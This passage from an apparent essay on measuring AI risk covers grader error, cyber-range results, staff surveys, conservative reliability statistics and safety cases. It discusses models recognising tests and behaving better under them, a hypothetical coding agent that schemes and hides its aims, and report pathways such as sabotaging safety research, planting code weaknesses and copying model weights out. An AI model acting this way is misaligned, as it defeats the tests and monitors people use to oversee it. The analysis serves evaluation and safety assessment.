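Test tasks may also represent the real danger poorly. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Luck cannot explain a gap of 61 points. A test's format can also mislead. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will mischaracterise risks in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The remedy is to build tasks closer to the danger and see whether the scores agree. The security firm Irregular, for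 instance, built a test on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Graders make mistakes too, and many of them are now AI models. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had three OpenAI models rate the severity of misbehaviour in conversations from 0 to 7 and compared their ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5 came closer to the experts than o3 did, and o3 closer than o1, so the same conversations would have yielded different results depending on the grader. If the tester knows how often her grader catches a real success and how often it reports a false one, she can correct the score:

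true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For example, if the grader catches 80% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, a measured success rate of 27.5% implies a true rate of 30%. If it catches only 60% of successes, the same measured rate implies a true rate of 41%. Asking experts to regrade a few hundred transcripts would show which catch rate is right, but a million more runs with the same grader would not.

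A model may also recognise a test and act differently as a result. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment, calls this recognition "evaluation awareness". Such awareness is hard to measure by counting how often a model mentions being tested. Anthropic found that a version of Claude Opus 4.6 trained to refuse fewer requests mentioned tests less often than the standard version, but expected both to recognise tests at a similar "low but nontrivial rate".

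Even a low rate of test recognition can matter. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of test situations if it did not recognise them as tests, but it recognises 5% of all tests and behaves well in those. If recognition is unrelated to misbehaviour, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1.9% instead of 2%. But if the model recognises every test in which it would have misbehaved, the measured rate is zero, and more tests of the same kind will not change that. Researchers can instead vary how realistic a test looks, search the model's internal activations for signs of recognition, or compare its behaviour in tests and in real use. METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

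Finally, the test set-up itself can be faulty, as when a broken tool lowers scores or a leaked answer raises them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how sensitive agents are to some of these faults by running the same tasks with and without deliberate tool timeouts and error responses, then dividing one accuracy by the other. Unplanned faults are harder to catch, and closely reading a few transcripts will often reveal more of them than another thousand runs.

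### Twenty-three break-ins on one network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a fault of this sort in its hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into by itself. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a test of whether models can find and exploit a way into a carefully designed network when nobody has deliberately planted one.

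AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, with a twelfth lost to an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards on purpose, but a configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they had no login credentials but in effect began like an attacker who already had a foothold.

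More runs would have measured the success rate more precisely. Both models succeeded in every run, so the calculation for clean records gives a 95% lower limit of 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. To raise that limit to 99%, AISI would have needed about 300 successes without a failure, which would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 a run. A government could afford that, but the expense would be hard to justify because a model that breaks into such a network four times in five already requires much the same precautions as one that always does.

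Further runs would also have given better figures for speed and cost. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline is the fastest time from 12 runs, and the fastest time tends to fall as testers add runs.

More runs on the same range could not have shown whether the models would have got in without the extra access, because all 23 successful runs began with it. They also could not have shown how the models would fare against a security team, since Zero Energy had automated controls but no people watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Addressing these limits requires new set-ups. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test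 an outside start and an existing foothold separately, and it should learn far more from this than from repeating the old runs.

The error affects the comparison between models less than it affects the individual results. If Sol had the same extra access, that access cannot explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed. The error matters more for OpenAI's classification of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework. One criterion for that rating is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI thinks its results support the rating, but they are stronger evidence that the models can complete an attack after gaining a foothold than that they can gain one.

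### Why failures prove less than successes

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of that run. A failure has more possible explanations. According to Thesis9, AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

To see how much a series of failures should reassure a tester, let a be the chance that her elicitation is good enough to draw out a capability if the model has it, and let p be the chance of success on each run when it is. A model that has the capability will then fail all n runs with probability

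(1 − a) + a × (1 − p)ⁿ

More runs drive the second term towards zero but leave 1 − a untouched. In this illustration, the tester starts with a 50% belief that the model has the capability, and p is 30%:

| Chance that elicitation is adequate | Belief in the capability after 10 failures | After 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 33% |
| 80% | 18% | 17% |
| 99% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

In the top two rows, the tester learns little more from failures after the first ten, and from then on only better elicitation can reassure her. Some developers already allow for this. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for the best available scaffolds and a model version that hardly ever refuses, and still treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

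Successes can also mislead, but they are easier to check than failures. An expert can read the transcript of a success and confirm that the attack worked and that the model did not find a leaked answer or benefit from a fault in the set-up. To check a failure, she would have to show that nobody could have done better with the same model.

### Sixteen opinions about one model

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development in important fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. Anthropic's tests could no longer support that conclusion. The model was at or near the top score on most tasks in one internal suite. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. More runs might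 have shown whether the true score was above or below 0.6, but the suite's designer had set that threshold by judgement, so a more precise score would have done little to show whether the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools.

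METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* treats the survey's sample size of 16 as a minor issue, although even if those people had been a random sample of staff and none had disagreed, up to 17% of their colleagues still might have. METR was more worried about the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% would both have picked that option. If Anthropic had surveyed 1,600 people and all of them had chosen it, the result would still have been compatible with a risk of almost 50%, which is too high to call very low.

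Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure, but it thought following up with just these people could bias the result towards lower risk. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Five in 16 is 31%, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so reinterpreting five answers changed the result more than sampling error normally would.

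METR had other doubts that a larger survey would not have resolved. Staff could tell from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to rule a capability in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trials of AI tools had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. METR also thought the survey covered too narrow a danger. A model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction would not fully automate research, but could still speed it up enough to be dangerous.

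METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of the model and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any risky field of science. This evidence could also be wrong, but it didn't depend on the survey's wording or the staff's shared assumptions, so it added more than extra respondents would have. For future surveys, METR recommended more people, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance", which would take almost no effort to add.

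### Choosing which evidence to buy

Evidence is worth paying for only if it could change what someone does. A developer deciding what to test next can therefore begin by listing the findings that would change her decision. For each one, she estimates how much of her doubt comes from chance and how much from ignorance, and then buys the evidence that reduces the larger part, provided that it is worth the price:

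value of a study = expected loss now − expected loss after seeing its results − its cost

This applies Bickford Smith and colleagues' measure of reducible uncertainty to the data from one particular study instead of to unlimited data. It also covers the exception to the rule, when the smaller part of the uncertainty is so easy to remove that it makes sense to remove it first.

The tester in the 80% row of the table above has seen 1,000 runs fail and believes there is a 17% chance that the model has a dangerous capability. Suppose that releasing a model with the capability unrestricted would cause a loss of 100, and restricting a model without it would cause a loss of 10. Her expected loss is 16.7 if she releases the model unrestricted and 8.3 if she restricts it, so she restricts it. Another 10,000 runs would almost certainly all fail and leave both expected losses unchanged, so they would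 not help her decide.

Now suppose she could hire an outside team that has a 90% chance of finding the capability if the model has it. The team has a 15% chance of finding it, in which case she keeps the restrictions and loses nothing. If the team finds nothing, her estimate of the chance that the model has the capability falls to 2%, and she can release the model freely. Hiring the team reduces her expected loss from 8.3 to 1.7, so it is worthwhile at any price up to the difference.

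The answer is different for a tester in the 99% row who has seen only ten failures. She thinks there is a 3.7% chance that the model has the capability, and she would release it with an expected loss of 3.7. Most of her remaining doubt is about whether the failures were luck, because a capable model would fail ten times in a row 2.8% of the time. Another 990 runs would cut her expected loss to about 1.0, so she should buy them if they cost less than the reduction of about 2.7.

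This rule's weakness is that nobody knows the size of a systematic error in advance, though past experience is some guide. If better elicitation has typically raised earlier models' scores by 10 or 20 points, a tester should assume it could do the same for the next model until she has tried it.

More test runs often help with AI agents, because their results vary a lot and the tests are so expensive that evaluators run them only a few times. On The Last Ones, an easier AISI range that simulates an attack on a company network, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This apparent doubling could be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.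 If the true rates were 30% and 60%, around 40 attempts by each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Testing an agent with too few runs can also make it look more consistent than it is. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, running each task several times and scoring an agent's consistency on that task as (2 × success rate − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With only five runs, an agent whose true success rate is 50% will score 0.2 on average, because five results can never split evenly. With 50 runs the average falls to 0.02, so adding runs nearly removes the distortion.

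Some differences are too small to be worth resolving. On AISI's hardest set of separate hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that this gap was within the margin of error. Each model would need about 4,200 independent attempts to give the same four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of that size. An official who would require the same safeguards for both models has no reason to pay for those attempts.

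## How much doubt a claim of rarity can bear

After testing, a developer may be 99% confident that her model fails on fewer than one task in 100,000. Someone who plans to use the model needs a single number, the chance that it will fail on the next task. That number has to include the 1% chance that the developer is wrong, which can easily account for nearly all of it.

British nuclear engineers met this problem in the early 1990s, when licensing the Sizewell B power station. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. At one stage, engineers seemed to be arguing that because they were reasonably confident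 of one in 10,000, they could claim one in 1,000 and treat it as the true value. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts this argument and works out when it is valid.

### Adding the doubt to the claim

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most y, and will say nothing more. Her doubt is x. The highest chance of failure that fits her statement comes from assuming the worst whether she is right or wrong:

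- If she is right, which has probability 1 − x, the system fails at a rate of exactly y. This contributes (1 − x) × y.
- If she is wrong, which has probability x, the system fails on every task. This contributes x.

The total is the lowest figure she can safely claim for the next task:

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

For the developer with 1% doubt about a rate of one in 100,000, this comes to 0.01001, about a thousand times the rate she was 99% confident in.

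To claim one in 10,000 with y at one in 100,000, she would need a doubt below about 9 in 100,000, or 99.991% confidence. Testing for a smaller y would hardly help, because even if y were zero, the permitted doubt would rise only to 10 in 100,000. If her doubt stayed at 1%, lowering y to one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion clean runs instead of 460,000, and would reduce her claim only from 1.001% to 1.0000001%.

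### A less harsh worst case

Certain failure is a harsh assumption, since few people would believe it of a system that they had seen complete some tasks. If the expert can argue that the failure rate is at most z even when she is wrong, her claim becomes

(1 − x) × y + x × z

With 1% doubt and y at one in 100,000, she can claim one in 10,000 if z is at most about 0.9%. A weak limit on how bad the system could be therefore helps her more than a much stronger claim about its probable performance.

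Clean runs can provide such a limit. Bishop and colleagues show that, after n clean runs, the worst case places the doubt on a failure rate high enough to matter but low enough to have produced no failures in those runs. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the rate is below one in 2,000. The lowest failure probability she can claim is 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after 50 clean runs. By the same formula, 41 clean runs would bring the developer's claim from one in 100 to just under one in 10,000.

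That is a lot to conclude from 41 runs, and it holds only for some kinds of doubt. Like the 3/n limit, the formula assumes that the tests represent real use and that the tester notices every failure. If the 1% is doubt about those assumptions, for example because the model may recognise tests, no number of clean runs can limit z. The developer is then left with x + y − xy, unless something else limits z, such as restrictions on what the model can do. Much of the doubt about serious AI misbehaviour is of this kind.

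The claim also never falls below y, no matter how long the clean record is, because the worst case puts all the expert's confidence at exactly y. To claim a lower value, she has to state a further belief.

### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which assigns a degree of belief to every possible failure rate. Few experts can honestly give one. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the result least favourable to the claim. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calls this "the worst support" those priors can give to a claim. The worst prior need not be what she believes, and it depends on the claim, so the worst prior for a claim about the next task may not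 be the worst for a claim about the next thousand.

Others would rather use a prior that expresses no opinion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, recommends treating all values as equally plausible until there is an accepted method for turning expert knowledge into a prior. This avoids unsupported opinions, but it is not always cautious, as Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) explain in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 50% chance of having no faults and, if it has any, considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. She then expects a faulty program to fail half the time. Although that looks pessimistic, 1,000 tasks without a failure almost rule out such a program, leaving her 99.95% sure that the next 1,000 will also succeed. The most cautious prior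 consistent with her 50% belief would leave her only 83% sure.

### What belief in fault-freeness adds

A system without faults survives any exposure. If P is the probability that a system is fault-free and q is its failure rate if it is not, then

chance of surviving n tasks = P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that must handle 10,000 tasks. An assessor can be 90% sure that it will handle them all without failing if she shows that its failure rate is at most one in 100,000, or if she is 90% sure that it is fault-free. Over a million tasks, that bound on the failure rate would give her almost no confidence that the system won't fail, while her belief that it is fault-free would still give her 90%.

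Clean operation then raises the chance of survival above P. The table applies their worst-case formula to a system with a clean record, and the second column uses the earlier formula for an observer with no prior belief:

| Future use, compared with the clean record | No prior belief | 50% belief in fault-freeness | 90% belief in fault-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 91% | 97% | 99.6% |
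| Equally long | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 10 times as long | 9% | 60% | 93% |
| 100 times as long | 1% | 52% | 90.5% |

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. An aircraft type may make only about 1,000 test flights before approval, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million by the time they wrote. They argue that certifiers can make predictions in stages and do not need to cover the whole lifetime at once. Development standards give certifiers confidence that the software is free of faults, and the test flights support a prediction for a small fleet over, say, six months. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a prediction for a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle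 Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for releasing self-driving cars. An AI developer could also widen access in stages, under the same conditions as for any other clean record.

Besides confidence that a system has no faults, we need evidence that limits how often it would fail if it did have them. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that the public would accept aircraft software with a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of failing catastrophically on one flight in 100.

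### After a failure

A single failure reduces the probability that the product is fault-free to zero. If the assessor stated no other belief, the worst-case chance of surviving any further task also falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this fragility an advantage, because engineers normally respond to a failure by withdrawing the product, finding the fault and making a new safety argument.

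*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to records that include failures. Suppose an assessor has stated only how likely the failure rate is to be below one in 10,000. The worst prior puts all of that probability on a rate of exactly zero, which one failure rules out. She is then left with only her belief in higher rates, which could be as high as certain failure. To avoid this, she needs a separate belief, backed by evidence, that the system is very good but not perfect, for example that its failure rate lies between one in a million and one in 10,000.

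Even then, the method requires many runs. An assessor who starts with all failure rates equally plausible needs 4,602 clean runs to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad replaced her prior with three belief bands taken from it, divided at failure rates of one in a million and one in 10,000, and found that she would then need 46,861 clean runs. If one run fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The worst-case method therefore requires about ten times as many runs when none fail, and about six times as many after one failure.

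If the middle band is too wide, no later record is long enough to restore high confidence. Suppose a program once thought likely to be fault-free has failed, and the most optimistic remaining belief is that its failure rate is below one in 100,000. The worst-case chance of it completing another 10,000 tasks without failure can then never exceed about 90%, however long its later record. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a developer fixes the fault, keeping the failure in the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count.

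Failure-free test runs can even lower worst-case confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this can happen when prior evidence is weak and the result of one run may depend on the one before. An assessor can then interpret a long series of successes as evidence that the system is not quite good enough.

### Intervals for four language models

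*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to AI. Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates the chance that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure. HIP-LLM also starts from a set of priors, but reports the whole range of results instead of only the worst.

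The model has three levels. The bottom level consists of kinds of task, each with its own unknown success rate. Related kinds form a domain, such as coding, and their success rates come from a shared distribution, so results on one coding test affect the estimate for another. The model treats domains as independent. The top level averages success rates across domains, weighted by the operational profile. The assessor gives ranges for four numbers that describe her beliefs about each domain, including how high its success rates are and how closely they cluster. A program then repeats the calculation for many combinations within those ranges and draws a band around the results.

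The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding tests and two reading tests. The tests were weighted by size, so reading made up 85% of the total. With this weighting, the expected chance of success on the next task was about 0.80 to 0.87. It fell quickly as the number of tasks grew.

One simulation used a known success rate of 0.586. With 1,900 tasks and the correct operational profile, the middle estimate ranged from 0.574 to 0.582 depending on the prior, and the widest 90% interval ran from 0.545 to 0.610. An existing method with a single prior gave an interval of 0.546 to 0.601, so allowing for doubt about the prior widened it by only about one percentage point. The results for larger samples are less trustworthy because, in two of three cases, the reported middle estimates all lie below the 90% interval, which is impossible in a correct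 calculation.

The mix of tasks mattered far more. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on the other. Raising the weight on the harder test from 10% to 90% would cut GPT-4o's average from 87% to 59%, while Sonnet 4.5's would fall only from 89% to 85%.

These intervals are narrow because failures were common and the data plentiful. For rare failures, the prior would matter much more. Suppose an assessor can't decide whether her prior knowledge should count as one past failure or a tenth of one. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, her expected failure rate is about one in 1,000 with the first choice and one in 10,000 with the second. After a million, both rates are about 1,000 times lower, but the first is still ten times the second. HIP-LLM also assumes that every task begins in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover agents that carry memory from one task to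 the next.

### What could justify a strong prior

A developer who wants to claim very rare failures therefore needs good grounds for confidence before testing starts. One possible ground is experience with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If its user had no prior opinion of the method, and each use is an independent trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that it succeeds again:

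(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, this leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. To get the doubt down to 9 in 100,000, a developer would need more than 11,000 successful models. Littlewood and Strigini think even this formula is probably optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. This is a serious problem for AI developers, who release new models because they can do things the old ones could not.

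The earlier products may also have run for years with faults that never showed, so no one can be certain they were successes. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that an assessor does not need certainty. She can treat a product with a long clean record as having "quasi-fault-freeness", meaning a failure rate so close to zero that it makes little difference over the planned use, and then apply worst-case reasoning to the new product. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) develops this idea. It addresses unseen faults, but leaves open whether the new product is similar enough to the earlier ones.

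Additional evidence from old operating conditions can also stop raising confidence in a system's safety. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that moves to new operating conditions and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises worst-case confidence in the car's safety from 84% to about 90%, where it levels off. That limit depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, including how she thinks the two sets of conditions compare.

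Proof could in principle support much stronger confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini object that people and proof-checking programs make mistakes, and that a proof is about a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce the first problem but not the second. In 1993, they thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no examples at the time. The second objection is severe for language models because a proof needs a specification and, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note, language models have none.

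Proof is more promising for a simple program that limits what the model can do. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes pairing a car's machine-learning system with conventional safety subsystems that are sufficient to avoid accidents and that engineers can verify rigorously. An AI developer could likewise try to verify the program that keeps an agent from reaching the internet. A successful proof would justify strong confidence only about harms that require internet access.

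Researchers might justify a strong prior if they could show which internal mechanisms produce a dangerous behaviour and that the model has none of them. Like a proof about a description of the model, this argument is weaker if the description leaves out part of the model. A more modest approach is to measure how well an inspection method finds flaws. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest combining the share of faults a method is known to catch with an estimate of how many faults to expect.

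Suppose researchers think a model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and their inspection catches 90% of such flaws. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. For it to fall to 9 in 100,000, the inspection could miss no more than about one flaw in 1,200. Under the 3/n rule, the researchers could show this with 95% confidence by planting about 3,700 flaws in trial models and finding them all. Even then, planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

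Controlling training, for example by keeping examples of a dangerous behaviour out of the data, could lower the 10% starting figure. But a developer can only learn how well this works from the models that result, which brings back the difficulty of using similar products as evidence. Combining several grounds gives limited help. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good process record followed by a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

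### Whether "no harmful goal" is a claim of fault-freeness

Bishop and colleagues think experts are more comfortable saying that a very simple system may be completely right than saying that a complex one is certainly imperfect but fails extremely rarely. A language model is complex, but its developer may still hope to make the first kind of statement about one property, by arguing that the model contains no harmful goal.

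Whether the claim that a model has no harmful goal is a claim of fault-freeness depends on what counts as a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo define a fault by the unsafe behaviour it would cause in the setting of interest. A model without a harmful goal could still cause a disaster by making a mistake or obeying a malicious user. The absence of such a goal therefore guarantees a zero rate only for harm that the model would cause in pursuit of one, and an assessor must estimate the rate of other harm separately.

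The claim also assumes that a model's weights either contain a goal or lack it. That may be true of a fixed aim acquired in training. But if some prompts can lead an otherwise harmless model to pursue a harmful aim, how often this happens depends on the prompts it receives, and the developer is again dealing with a failure rate.

She could restate the claim in terms of behaviour, as a claim that no input within a stated range will lead the model to pursue certain specified aims. That is a claim of fault-freeness, and it would carry over to any new use with the same range of inputs and the same requirements. But new uses of a general-purpose model often widen the range of inputs.

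If "no input" is too strong, she can claim quasi-fault-freeness instead, but then the number of tasks matters again. Suppose she is 90% confident that the model pursues such an aim on at most one task in a billion. In the worst case, the chance of completing a million tasks without an incident is still about 90%, but for a billion tasks it is only 33%.

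## How safety cases and company risk reports record doubt

A developer who believes that her model has no harmful goal, but is not certain, has to write down her doubt so that others can act on it. In a safety case, she attaches the doubt to the particular claim it calls into question, whereas in a company's risk report she mostly has to express it through words such as "unlikely" and "low".

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

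The writer of a safety case starts with the claim she wants others to accept and breaks it into smaller claims until a test, measurement or inspection can support each one. She also has to argue that the smaller claims together establish the larger one. The larger claim can be in doubt because the evidence is weak or because she may have left something out, in which case it could be false even if every smaller claim is true.

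Either way the doubt is ignorance, even if the claim itself is about a failure rate.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2021, is a method for building and challenging safety cases. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which writers reach when they have searched hard for defeaters, or reasons the claim might fail, and none remains that would change the decision. Barrett and colleagues use the method to set out the support for a claim, collect its defeaters, and then weigh the risk from doubts that nobody could remove.

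Barrett and colleagues use the example of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people and which wants an AI coding agent to write product code. The agent might scheme, meaning it would pursue its own aims and hide them. One claim in the safety case is about taking the agent down if it schemes, and they raise three challenges to the timing. Staff might respond too slowly after detecting the problem. The agent's abilities might grow during the period the claim covers. Code the agent wrote might already be in customers' robots.

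Running more tests on the agent would not answer any of these. RobotCorp could deal with the shipped code by changing the system, such as by having a person check the agent's code before release, or by narrowing the claim to code it has not yet shipped. If it can do neither, the doubt stays in the case as a residual risk, and someone has to judge whether it is small enough.

### Putting a number on an argument

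It is tempting to turn all this into a single percentage. Suppose a claim needs five smaller claims to be true, and the writer is 98% confident of each. If her doubts are independent, her confidence in the whole is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If they all come down to one shared doubt, it is 98%. Whatever the connection between them,

confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − sum of the doubts about the parts

so it cannot be below 90%, provided that she has left nothing out. With 100 smaller claims at 99% each, though, her confidence in the whole could be anything from 0% to 99%, and treating the doubts as independent gives 37%. At that size, the number depends mostly on how finely she divided the argument and what she assumed about the links between her doubts.

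In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, though the attempt led to improvements in the case. To make the estimates for the lowest-level claims easier to reproduce, they had language models act as a panel of experts who give estimates and then revise them. Such estimates can be reproducible and still wrong, because models share many of their errors. The paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

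Two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, had already raised a more basic objection. In a 2017 review of techniques for calculating confidence in such arguments, they found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered a worked example with a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also give implausible ones. Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is to use probabilities only after establishing that the argument is logically sound, so that no number can make up for a gap in the reasoning. That is a good rule, but the estimates the argument rests on still come from somebody's judgement. The numbers are probably more useful for ranking doubts than for telling an executive how safe the system is.

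### Examining the person who decides

Even a sound argument with sensible numbers does not guarantee that the executive who approves a system has understood it. Barrett and colleagues would require her to write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case whose top claim is that she understands enough to make the decision. She has to support that claim for four subjects: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and why the decision is framed as it is. For each subject, she must show that she can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, which makes twenty checks in all.

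Prediction is probably the hardest of these to fake. If she understands why a monitor should catch a certain kind of sabotage, she can predict how it will do on a new version of the test. A bad prediction exposes a gap in her understanding that a well-written summary would hide. She keeps a register of what she doesn't understand and notes whether each gap matters. She also records unease that she can't yet justify, since it may point to a defeater that nobody has put into words.

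The method also requires writers to search for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but may be true enough for the decision. One example is the 3/n limit's assumption that test prompts and real prompts have exactly the same mix. A writer who lists it then has to argue how far the two mixes could differ before the conclusion fails.

The evidence for the method so far comes from two trials that Barrett and colleagues ran themselves, one on RobotCorp and one on the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that the analysis changed the decision and the system as well as the paperwork. But nobody has yet taken the tests they devised for decision-makers, so it is unclear whether those tests can distinguish an executive who understands the system from one coached by her staff. The tests could also show that nobody understands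 the system well enough. Barrett and colleagues think it may be useful to know that people cannot understand a highly advanced AI.

### Anthropic's eight claims

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has numbered claims and sub-claims like a safety case, though the report is not formally one. Anthropic assessed its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. The chapter considers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it, on its own initiative, to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including sabotaging safety research, planting weaknesses in code for future misaligned models to exploit, copying its own weights out of the company, and undermining decisions in major governments.

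Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. It has three parts: harm through the eight pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose. Anthropic then divides the harm through the eight pathways by the kind of misalignment behind it. Misalignment is known if staff have reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear over a broad range of inputs, so that testers should have met it, and context-dependent if it needs conditions narrow enough for them to have missed. For each kind,

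risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unprevented

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts these formulas as true by definition but does not know how anyone would add up the harm from individual computations.

Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is not a term in the sum, though it supports many of the terms. The other seven claims supply the values. The last column of this table applies the rule of naming the repeated trial, which here is one task for a finished model:

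| Term | Anthropic's judgement | Mostly chance or ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment: chance that it occurs | High, since staff have observed it | Chance, because monitors can count how often it happens |
| Known misalignment: expected harm | Low (Claim 2) | Chance for behaviour like that already seen, ignorance about whether it could turn into something worse |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment: chance that it occurs | Very low (Claim 3) | Ignorance, because the models either have it or lack it |
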